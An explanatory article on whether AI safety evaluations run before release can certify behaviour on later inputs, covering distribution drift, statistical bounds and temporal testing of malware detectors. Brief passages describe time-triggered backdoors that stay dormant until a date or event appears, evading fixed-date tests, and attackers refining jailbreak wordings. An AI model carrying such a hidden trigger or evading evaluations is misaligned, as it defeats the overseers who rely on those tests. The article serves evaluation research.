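# Can safety evaluations done today certify model behaviour on inputs from later dates?

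## What the question asks: later inputs, drift and certification

A safety evaluation tests how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves or what it can do. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. A company might test a model in June, find no serious failures and release it. The following March, users ask the model about events from the winter, and software adds a March date to each conversation. None of these inputs existed in June, and the question is what the June tests establish about the model's responses to them.

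### The model, its inputs and its tests

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text, using patterns from a very large body of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. After training, the weights stay the same unless the developer trains the model further. If the company in the example has left its model alone, the March and June models have the same weights, and the same input would produce the same range of possible answers. There is a range because most products pick each word partly at random. Since the weights are the same, any real change in behaviour has to come from outside them.

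Users write only part of the prompt, the text that goes into the model. The provider's software places a system prompt before their message, a block of instructions and background facts that most users never see. The AI company Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude models. Its *System prompts* says that the company's website and mobile apps supply the current date this way at the start of every conversation, and that the company revises the text from time to time. Many models that anyone can download do something similar with a chat template, which *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) describes as code that reads the computer's clock and writes the date into a preamble above the user's message. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often cannot control this line. The date changes every day, so the same question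 typed in March and in June makes two different prompts.

A model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which came out that June. Some models are still in use years after their cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026), a system prompt from May 2026, gives August 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge and has a blank that software fills with the current date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, the prompt for a more recent model, describes that model as part of an earlier generation that remains available to people who prefer it, and names newer models. Anthropic must have rewritten that text after the model's release, which puts it in roughly the same situation as the company in the example.

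Models can also be wrong about events from before their cutoff. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. Yet Anthropic gives August 2025 as the cutoff for the 4.6 models, about seven months after the inauguration.

Pre-deployment evaluations test a model before its release. Some measure behaviour, for example by sending the model several hundred requests for help with crimes and counting how often it complies. Others measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a practice computer network. Either way, the testers can only choose prompts they can think of at the time. Bengio and colleagues note that when a system may face a very large set of situations, developers typically cannot anticipate and test every one. Some of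 the situations that matter in March did not exist when the testers chose their prompts the previous June.

### Three senses of "later input"

An input can be later than the test in its stated date, in its subject matter or in its author.

The stated date is the current date given in the prompt. If someone asks for help with a cover letter in June and repeats the request word for word the following March, the two inputs differ only in the line of the system prompt that states the date. That line doesn't affect what makes a cover letter good. A tester in June can produce the March input exactly by typing a March date.

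Inputs about later events are different because the events have not happened when the test is written. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for a different model, contains a notice about the suspension because it happened after that model's training cutoff. Before June 12, a test writer could only have included a question about the suspension by guessing.

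Later inputs also come from users who have adapted to the model, including attackers. For example, someone might find a wording in February that gets forbidden requests past the model's refusals, and by March it might be widely shared online. A prompt that uses this wording may mention no recent event and carry no date. It is late only because its author has had months to study the released model. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists the way people adapt to the systems they use among the reasons evidence about an AI system may become obsolete in months or even weeks. This is probably the hardest kind of later input to reproduce in advance, since the test team would have to be as inventive as all the model's future attackers.

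### What can change after the test

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the right response to each input stays the same. If X is the input and Y the right response, P(X) differs between March and June while P(Y | X) does not. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this "pure covariate drift" to distinguish it from cases in which both change.

A model's overall failure rate can change when the mix of requests changes, even if the model responds to each kind of request exactly as before. Suppose a model fails on 1% of everyday requests and 20% of requests about medicines. In June, requests about medicines make up 5% of the traffic, and the overall failure rate is just under 2%. By March, after a shortage of a common drug, they make up 30%, and the rate is 6.7%. Testers who had measured the two kinds separately in June could calculate the March rate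 from those results, but only if they knew the new mix and the June test had covered every kind of request in the March traffic.

The right response to an unchanged input can also change between the two dates. This is called concept drift, a change in P(Y | X). For example, the Opus 5 system prompt instructs the model to refer people who need support with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the NEDA helpline, which no longer operates. A model that recommended the NEDA helpline would once have passed any reasonable test of crisis advice, but the same answer now sends a person in distress to a disconnected service. Running the old test again would not reveal the problem, because its answer key still marks the response as correct. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks,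 makes a similar point. It says concept drift is harder to observe and more damaging than a change in the mix of inputs, because the data can look the same after the rule for judging it has stopped being valid.

*A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) recommends reweighting the old data or adapting the model to the new setting when only the inputs have shifted. For concept drift, it recommends monitoring the model continuously and updating it.

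Research on malware (harmful software) customarily calls every such change "concept drift". *Transcending Transcend* (2020) and *ADAPT* (2025) both use the term this way after first giving the narrow definition. Both also distinguish label shift, a change in how common each class is, as when malware makes up a growing share of all new programs. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) defines concept drift as any change over time in the statistical properties of the data. A result about "concept drift" in a security paper may therefore concern only a change in the mix of files. The word "drift" on its own covers all of these changes.

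Language models add a complication because their input often includes the date. Someone who asks "Who is the president?" in 2024 and again in 2026 types the same words but should get different answers. If the input is only the typed words, this is concept drift. If it also includes a system prompt that gives the date, the two inputs differ, and each has one right answer that doesn't change. Both definitions are valid, so a claim about failure rates "on the same inputs" is ambiguous unless its author says which one applies.

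The model can also change. Developers often train a released model further to correct faults or add recent knowledge, and may keep its name. The June result then applies to weights that nobody is using any more. In principle, this is the easiest change to deal with, because the developer knows about it and can test again.

Changes in the software around the model are easier to overlook. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding scaffolding, extra programs that let it plan, search the web or operate other software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that tests of the bare model mischaracterise its safety inside such an agent. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on how to validate agents and describe several ways a claim made at release can go out of date: stored memory fills up with assumptions that no longer hold, a tool's interface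 changes its meaning without notice, or the workload shifts. They call this evidence decay and observe that it can happen even if the system never fails a release-time test. Only 14 of the 262 papers focused mainly on this sort of change over time.

Sometimes the surrounding software also selects which model answers. Anthropic redirects some queries from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, on average in under 5% of sessions, and says it is still adjusting the filter that does this. Each adjustment changes what users get, though the weights of both models stay the same.

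### Certifying, predicting and informing

A developer whose model passed its safety tests in June could make stronger or weaker claims about its behaviour the following March. The strongest is a certificate, which states, with a given level of confidence, that the failure rate will stay below a given bound for specified inputs over a specified period. An example is "fewer than one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations with adult users in Britain, until the end of March, with 95% confidence". The statement "the model passed our safety tests" is not a certificate, because it gives no bound, inputs, period or confidence level.

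Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three requirements for inferring a model's behaviour in use from its test results. (A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its faults.) The test must be large enough to tell a real difference from chance. Its inputs must represent those the model will receive in use. Good results must also extend beyond the particular prompts in the test, so that a pass reflects a lasting property of the model rather than success on those prompts alone.

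Later inputs mainly challenge the requirement that the test be representative. A clean result limits the failure rate on the mix of inputs the testers sampled from. Kaur argues that it sets no limit on the rate for a different mix without an assumption that links the two. Suppose a model tested in June fails on every prompt about a certain event the following February and on no others. The test contains no such prompts, so it comes back clean whether it has a hundred items or a million. If most people in March ask about that event, most conversations go wrong. The linking assumption might be that the March mix will differ from the June mix by no more than a stated amount, or that the model's safety does not depend on how recent the subject is. Either would be enough, but each is a claim about the future or the model that needs evidence beyond the clean result.

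A developer can also narrow a safety claim so that there are fewer ways for it to fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In the example, a fictional company makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the code. The claim covers only three months and a stated version of the model with stated scaffolding and permissions. These limits account for changes to the model and its tools, but they don't fix the inputs the agent will receive during those three months.

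Testing alone may not be enough to support even a narrow certificate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to pursue hidden goals undetected. The review holds that behavioural tests of a system whose inner workings are opaque cannot by themselves support a high-stakes decision. It bases this on experience in other safety-critical industries, which is strong evidence but not proof about language models.

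A prediction is a weaker claim than a certification. It is an estimate, for example of the failure rate in March, and it can turn out wrong even if the reasoning behind it was sound. Trusting a prediction requires a track record of similar estimates that were later compared with what happened, which is how weather services earn their credibility. That record only supports predictions about the kinds of cases it covers. A forecaster who has done well on ordinary traffic has not yet shown that they can predict failures under a new kind of attack.

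Often a test only provides information about a model. If testers got the model to write working malware in June, it will still be able to do so in March if its weights are the same. A failure therefore stays informative in a way that a clean result does not. A result is informative as long as the testers ran the test properly and reported the conditions, including the model version, the tools and the date in the prompt.

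### Three mechanisms

If a model behaves worse than earlier tests suggested, although nobody has changed its weights or tools, the cause may be drift, meaning that people are asking different things or the right answers have changed. Drift can occur even when prompts contain no dates, and detecting it requires newer test material.

A model may instead show date-conditioned behaviour, meaning that its response changes with the stated date while the rest of the input stays the same. This is sometimes appropriate, as when a model uses the date to work out a person's age. Where the date should make no difference, testers can check whether it does by sending the same prompt with several dates.

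The remaining possibility is a time-triggered backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave normally until its input shows that a certain time has come. The sign can be the date line or a mention of some event, so trying other dates might not set it off. Zahran and colleagues distinguish these trained-in triggers from date sensitivity in models that nobody has tampered with, although a few outputs may not be enough to tell one from the other. For ordinary date sensitivity, they recommend fixing the date in every test run so that results are repeatable. However, a test suite with its date fixed in June would never trigger a backdoor set for March.

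## What test results prove about inputs not yet seen

Suppose the company in the example runs 300,000 test conversations with its model in June and finds no harmful answers. That result supports a certificate for the following March if four premises hold:

1. The test conversations are an independent random sample of the conversations people have with the model in June.
2. The March conversations come from the same distribution, so every kind of conversation is as common in March as it was in June.
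3. The model and the software around it stay the same.
4. The testers detect every harmful answer.

The company can change its model, its sampling and its detection of failures, but it can't control what people will ask in March.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a random input. The model passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

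(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples larger than 30, to caution them against treating a complication rate of zero as proof of safety.

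With n = 300,000 and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. For 99% confidence, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6 and the bound becomes about 1 in 65,000. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a model that holds ten million conversations a month would give about a hundred harmful answers a month.

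The calculation assumes that the n trials are independent. If a test team writes 300 scenarios and a program turns each into 1,000 variants, the variants of one scenario will tend to pass or fail together. The test may then provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, for which the bound is 1 in 100.

The bound also weakens if the testers' grading software misses harmful answers. If it misses a share m of them, a test that finds no failures limits only the rate of detectable failures, and the bound on all failures becomes 3/(n(1 − m)). Missing half of the harmful answers doubles the bound to 1 in 50,000. The share missed can rise after June if the answer key goes out of date, as with the eating-disorder helpline.

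### When the mix of inputs changes

The March conversations may not come from the June distribution. A standard measure of how much the two distributions differ is the total variation distance, d. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible inputs, between a set's share of the June traffic and its share of the March traffic. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common.

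The inputs on which the model fails form one of these sets, so their share of the traffic cannot grow by more than d. (The result also holds for a model that answers partly at random, with a failure probability for each input.) Therefore:

later failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

If the old failure rate is at most 0.00001 and the distance is 0.001, the later rate is at most 0.00101, or about 1 in 990. A change affecting one conversation in a thousand raises the bound about a hundredfold because the June test does not rule out a model that fails on every changed conversation, like the earlier example of a model that fails on every prompt about a February event.

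The correct answer to a given input can also change over time, which is called concept drift. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift over pairs of an input and its correct label. If d measures the distance between distributions of these pairs, the same inequality covers concept drift.

A different bound uses the density ratio, which is an input's probability in March divided by its probability in June. If the ratio is never above M, each failing input contributes at most M times as much to the failure rate as it did before:

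later failure rate ≤ M × old failure rate

Liu and colleagues describe importance weighting as a way to train a model for a new setting. It multiplies the loss on each old example by that example's density ratio, which is how likely the example is in the new setting relative to the old one. The average of these weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the new setting. If no ratio exceeds M, the failure rate in the new setting is at most M times the old rate. With a largest ratio of 5, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could rise to at most 1 in 20,000. Reweighting can't reveal problems after a test with no failures, because a weighted average of zeros is still zero.

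The medicines example from the previous section shows how loose the two bounds can be. Requests about medicines grew from 5% to 30% of traffic. If the mix of requests within each kind stayed the same, the largest ratio is 6 and the total variation distance is 0.25. The March failure rate could then be as high as 11.7% under the ratio bound and almost 27% under the distance bound, while the actual rate was 6.7%.

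The density-ratio bound doesn't work when wholly new kinds of input appear. Before Claude Fable 5 was suspended, the probability of a question about the suspension was roughly zero, and dividing by zero gives no finite M. This happens even if only one later conversation in a million concerns the suspension. A mixed bound handles this case better. It assumes that the model fails on all the new kinds of input and applies the ratio bound to the rest of the traffic.

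| Assumption about the March inputs | Bound on the March failure rate after 300,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Same distribution as in June | 1 in 100,000 |
| No input more than 5 times as common as in June | 1 in 20,000 |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.001 | about 1 in 990 |
| 0.1% wholly new, the rest at most 5 times as common | about 1 in 950 |
| No limit on the change | none |

A larger test would barely improve the bounds in the two rows that allow for new material. With three million clean trials, the bound for a distance of 0.001 would still be about 1 in 1,000.

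### Why nobody knows the distance in advance

The March prompts do not exist in June, so any figure for d or M is a forecast. Even in March, with full logs from both months, the company could not calculate either number reliably. Long prompts almost never repeat word for word, so two samples have few prompts in common whether or not they come from the same distribution. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, object to the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, because it cannot be estimated accurately and efficiently from finite samples. Liu and colleagues likewise say that an exact formula for the distributions is often intractable for complex data. The largest density ratio is no easier to estimate, since it may depend on inputs so rare that the June sample contains none.

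Sorting prompts into topics makes the comparison possible but can hide changes. Merging prompts into one category can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it, so the distance between topic distributions is only a lower bound on the distance between the full prompt distributions. For example, medical questions might stay at 5% of all prompts while shifting to a new drug.

The date stated in each prompt also causes a problem. Every March prompt contains a March date, and no June prompt does unless a tester typed one in. If the date counts as part of the prompt, the two sets of prompts do not overlap, so d is 1 and M is infinite even if users type the same words in both months. To get a useful bound, the analyst has to leave the date out of the comparison, which assumes that the date does not affect whether the model fails. A time-triggered backdoor would violate this assumption.

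Mohri and Muñoz Medina propose a more relevant measure, the discrepancy, which is the largest change in expected loss between two distributions for any model in a given family. If the family contains only the released model, the discrepancy is the change in that model's failure rate, which is what the company wanted to know. To measure it, the company would have to run a new test by collecting March conversations and grading the answers.

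Past changes can still suggest a plausible value, and malware researchers have measured how quickly their detectors lose accuracy. Such a value supports a prediction, but certification would require assurance that the coming months will resemble past ones.

### Guarantees under gradual drift

Some mathematical guarantees allow the inputs to change. Conformal prediction puts reliable error margins around the output of any predictive model. In its simplest form, the user records the size of the model's error on each of a set of cases not used in training. With 999 cases and a target of 90%, the margin is the 900th smallest error. If a new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the thousand cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank, so the margin covers it at least 90% of the time. The method also works with scores other than prediction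 error, so a safety team could use it to set an alarm threshold on a score for how harmful an answer looks.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, dropped the exchangeability requirement. Their method gives each old case i a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. For a target of 1 − α, they prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ))

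Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. R(Z) is the list of errors, R(Zⁱ) is the same list after swapping case i with the new case, and d is again the total variation distance. An old case therefore lowers coverage only slightly if swapping it with the new one would be hard to detect. Because the formula uses errors instead of raw inputs, changes that don't affect the errors, such as a different but irrelevant date in the prompt, don't lower coverage.

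The theorem holds for any data, but it is useful only if the sum is small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests giving more weight to recent data. However, low weights reduce the effective sample size and widen the margins. If every weight is zero, no coverage is lost, but the margin is infinite.

Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage for two patterns of change, assuming independent cases. Under gradual drift, the distance from the new case grows by at most ε with each step back in time, and the weights shrink by a factor ρ per step. The loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, that is 2 percentage points, so a 90% target still gives at least 88% coverage. After a sudden change k steps ago, the loss is at most ρ^k. With the same ρ, this bound guarantees no coverage just after the change, and it falls below 1 percentage point only after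 about 460 further cases.

They also tested the method on 3,444 records of electricity use and prices in two Australian states, spanning two and a half years in the 1990s. They predicted the transfer of electricity between the states, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases and the weighted version 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the records to remove any drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which suggests that drift had caused the earlier shortfall.

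This is good evidence for the method in its intended use. At each step, though, the method had every earlier outcome and predicted only the next one. In June, the company has no graded conversations from July to February, so its situation is closer to the paper's election example, where the researchers used counties in the US Eastern time zone to predict vote changes in all the others. Ordinary conformal prediction covered only 74.3% of those other counties.

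The additive loss of coverage is also a problem when the target failure rate is very low. A loss of two percentage points matters little when the target is 90% coverage, but it far exceeds a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Barber and colleagues give an alternative bound for independent data, in which the error rate rises from α to at most α/(1 − ε). It requires the old data to be a mixture in which a share 1 − ε already follows the new distribution. This is the density-ratio condition with M = 1/(1 − ε), and it likewise fails for wholly new inputs. Barber and colleagues state that if the new case does not resemble the old data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same additive bound, so it too depends on small distances.

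There is a similar result in learning theory for models that learn from drifting data. Mohri and Muñoz Medina bound a model's later loss by its average past loss plus terms for sampling error, the complexity of the model family and the average discrepancy between the past distributions and the later one. More data shrinks the sampling and complexity terms but not the discrepancy, which may grow if the extra data is older. They therefore analyse an algorithm that learns only from the most recent examples. If the discrepancy between consecutive steps is at most Δ, the algorithm's excess error is of order (dΔ)^(1/3), where d now stands for the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model family is. Ignoring constants and taking d = 1, a drift of one in a million per step still allows an excess error of about 1%.

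*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) covers the case where the inputs stay the same and only the right answers change. The best general result it reports guarantees an error rate of ε if the drift per step is no more than about ε²/d, where d measures the complexity of the model family. For an error rate of 1 in 100,000, this limits drift to about one part in ten billion per step, even for the simplest model family.

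These results require a known limit on the drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) calls this requirement often unrealistic and removes it by adapting to the drift in the samples. But the algorithm is designed to do well on the current distribution, so in June it could adapt only to drift that had already happened.

If a model is fixed and the total variation distance between one day's inputs and the next day's is at most Δ, its failure rate can rise by at most Δ per day. Over the roughly 270 days from June to March, a Δ of 0.001 allows a rise of up to 27 percentage points. To guarantee that the rise stays below 1 in 100,000, the company would have to show that Δ is under about 1 in 27 million.

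### The limits of testing in safety-critical software

Engineers met these problems decades ago, when computers began controlling aircraft and nuclear plants. In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one test copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

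This problem only partly applies to language models, because testers can run thousands of copies at once and a target of 1 in 100,000 conversations is far more modest. Butler and Finelli allow that a system with few inputs and very fast tests could be an exception. But their calculation assumes a constant probability of failure per input. In a footnote, they explain that if it varied, testers would have to estimate it separately for every point in time that matters, with the system in the state it would be in then. For the company, this would mean testing in June under March conditions.

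They also warn against multiplying failure rates. If three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. In reality they might fail together once in ten million hours, and a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. In one experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. AI developers are similarly tempted to multiply the failure rates of a model and the filter behind it. A later event missing from the training data of both could easily make both fail at once.

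Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, set the same requirement as Kaur, that test inputs represent those in use (what engineers call a representative operational profile). They say that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Mechanical engineers can test a part under more stress than it will ever undergo in use, but software has no equivalent, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

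Their own analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system runs for a further time t without failure, after a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 300,000 clean conversations, the chance of another 300,000 without a failure is therefore only about one half. The chance of ten million more is about 3%, and even that assumes the inputs do not change. A strong prior belief would give better odds, but the observer needs evidence for it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests for a thousand hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must already believe in that figure before testing starts. One response is to design the surrounding system so that nobody relies on such figures. Littlewood and Strigini cite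 British nuclear guidelines under which safety assessments could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

Other writers have been more hopeful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends using prior knowledge when a test has found no failures. It argues that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations.

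That is a fair argument for using everything the company knows, but for later inputs the prior may matter far more than the test. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that, by March, one conversation in a thousand will be of a new kind on which the model always fails. This adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected failure rate. With a uniform prior, the clean test gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 300,000 on familiar inputs, so about 97% of the total comes from the guess about new inputs. A Bayesian calculation usefully makes that guess explicit, but the June data cannot confirm it.

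### Attackers who choose their inputs

Average failure rates are least informative about attackers, because attackers look for the inputs that make the model fail. If a model fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts, sending such prompts at random takes about 100,000 attempts, on average, to find a failure. A skilled attacker can find one in fewer attempts by studying and refining prompts that almost work. Once a prompt works reliably, the model fails nearly every time the attacker uses it, even though that prompt may have had almost no chance of appearing in the June sample.

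A test on randomly sampled inputs can bound a model's average failure rate over the distribution they came from, but an attacker needs only one input that makes the model fail. A test with no failures cannot rule out a prompt on which the model always fails, no matter how large the test is. If such a prompt spreads until it is used in one conversation in a thousand, the overall failure rate will be at least 1 in 1,000, even though the model has not changed.

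Learning theory has results for hostile inputs. Mohri and Muñoz Medina describe the online setting, where researchers usually make no assumption about the distribution of inputs, so an adversary may choose them. These guarantees generally apply to a learner that corrects itself as it goes along. A released model with fixed weights does not learn from a successful attack, so the same prompt keeps working until the developer intervenes.

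Testers can instead sample attackers. Suppose 300 randomly chosen attackers each spend a week on the model and none succeeds. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attackers of that kind would succeed in a week. This figure is more useful than a failure rate on ordinary prompts. But it applies in March only if the attackers then have similar skill, time and knowledge, and by then they may have had nine months with the model.

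## How security researchers test detectors across time

Malware authors have always had months to study the detectors they want to evade, and researchers keep dated copies of the malware. With those copies, a researcher can train a detector on one year's software and test it on the next year's. The detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort software into harmful and harmless. AI companies now use similar classifiers to filter misuse of language models, and a few studies have tested whether those also lose accuracy over time.

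### Why random splits flatter a detector

To test a classifier, researchers hold back some of their examples, train on the rest, and compare the classifier's predictions on the held-back examples with the known answers. They usually choose the held-back examples at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten random parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

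Malware comes in families of programs that share much of their code, because malware writers rework what they already have. If a data set contains fifty variants of one family, a random split puts about 45 of them in the training data and five in the test. The classifier then only has to spot close relatives of programs it has already seen. In use, it also has to detect families written after its training ended. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argue in *TESSERACT* (2018) that this kind of testing inflated the published scores of Android malware detectors, some of which had reached 0.99 out of 1.

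A random split draws the training and test inputs from the same distribution, so it gives a fair estimate of the error rate as long as nothing changes.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of malware it catches, or one minus the false negative rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

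A detector needs both to be high, since flagging every app would give perfect recall and very poor precision.

### Three rules for a realistic test

Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints on tests of malware detectors. The most obvious is that every training app must be strictly older than every test app. Otherwise the classifier learns from data that would not have been available when the test apps appeared.

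The harmless and harmful apps must also come from the same period. Researchers often take them from separate collections, which may cover different years. A classifier can then score well by telling old apps from new ones. For example, if all the malware is from 2013 and all the harmless apps are from 2015, any app in the test that uses a function added to Android in 2014 must be harmless. This shortcut fails in practice because new apps can be either harmless or harmful.

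Finally, the share of malware in the test must be realistic. For example, a detector might catch 80% of malware and raise false alarms on 2% of harmless apps. In a test of 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 18 false ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 of the apps were malware, it would raise 720 correct alarms and 2 false ones, and its F1 would rise to 0.89. The same detector would score higher because the test had fewer harmless apps that could trigger false alarms. Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 19%, and Pendlebury and colleagues used 10%. They call mistakes about dates temporal bias and mistakes about the share of malware spatial bias.

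Information from the future can also leak in after training. Researchers have to set a detector's alarm threshold and usually choose among several trained versions. If they use results from the test period to make either choice, they rely on information nobody would have had at release. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, avoided this when they retested systems that look for intruders in records of a computer's activity. They made every choice without using data from the final period, and compared the learned detectors with a list of the program names and file paths that appeared in the training period. Across their four main data sets, the list matched or beat the established detectors on key measures. Detectors that score well on such data may therefore be doing little more than noticing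 unfamiliar names.

### Area Under Time

A detector tested month by month gets a series of scores, which makes it awkward to compare with another. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise the series as the Area Under Time, or AUT. If f(xₖ) is the score in month k and there are N months, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months. The neighbouring pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, which add up to 2.10, and dividing by three gives an AUT of 0.70. A detector that made no mistakes in any month would have an AUT of 1.

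The same four scores in reverse order also give 0.70, as does a steady 0.7. AUT is useful for choosing between detectors over a stated period, but it doesn't show whether a detector still works well at the end of that period. In the example, the 0.5 matters much more than the 0.70 to someone relying on the detector in month five.

### What happened to the scores

Pendlebury and colleagues applied these rules to 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malware. They trained each detector on the apps from 2014 and tested it on each month of 2015 and 2016. They labelled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. They counted an app as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and excluded apps flagged by one to three.

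They stopped at 2016 partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Anyone measuring a detector's decline as it happened would have had unreliable answers for the most recent months.

The tests covered three detectors. DREBIN uses a simple linear model to weigh features such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. MaMaDroid models the patterns of calls between functions. The third is a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN.

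With random splits, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers put the data in date order, DREBIN's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32. Malware made up 10% of the apps in both tests, so the order of the data accounts for the whole difference. Most of DREBIN's errors were misses. Over the two test years, it let 3,851 malicious apps through and raised 965 false alarms.

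MaMaDroid's score also rose when its harmless and harmful apps came from different periods, reaching 0.65, about twice its realistic score. Mismatched periods can also lower a score. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study with more data, found that they cut DREBIN's score from 0.47 to 0.30.

The ranking of the detectors also changed. MaMaDroid had the best score of the three in the original papers, but its 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. With a realistic share of malware and random splits, DREBIN and the neural network were about level. Under all three rules, the neural network came first with an AUT of 0.64 over 24 months, followed by DREBIN with 0.58 and MaMaDroid with 0.32. But DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months, so the better choice depended on how long the owner planned to leave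 the detector unchanged.

That ranking also changed when Kan and colleagues extended the data to 259,230 apps and the test period to four years, again training on apps from 2014. DREBIN and the neural network scored 0.85 and 0.84 with random splits, but their AUTs over 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. The neural network's advantage lasted two years and then disappeared. Kan and colleagues also examined detectors of malicious Windows programs and PDF files, and found less drift in them.

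Their results for shorter periods show that a detector's recent performance can be a poor guide to its future. DREBIN's AUT was 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74 in the first three quarters after training, then fell to 0.62 and 0.50 in the next two. Extrapolating from the first nine months would have suggested almost no decline. AUT dropped to 0.31 at the start of the third year, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and ended at 0.14, a path that no smooth curve fitted to the first year would have predicted.

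### Longer records

Two newer data sets run to 2025. One, described in *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. The researchers trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for a same-period test. The best classifier on that test had an F1 of 0.97, but it averaged 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025, with large differences from year to year.

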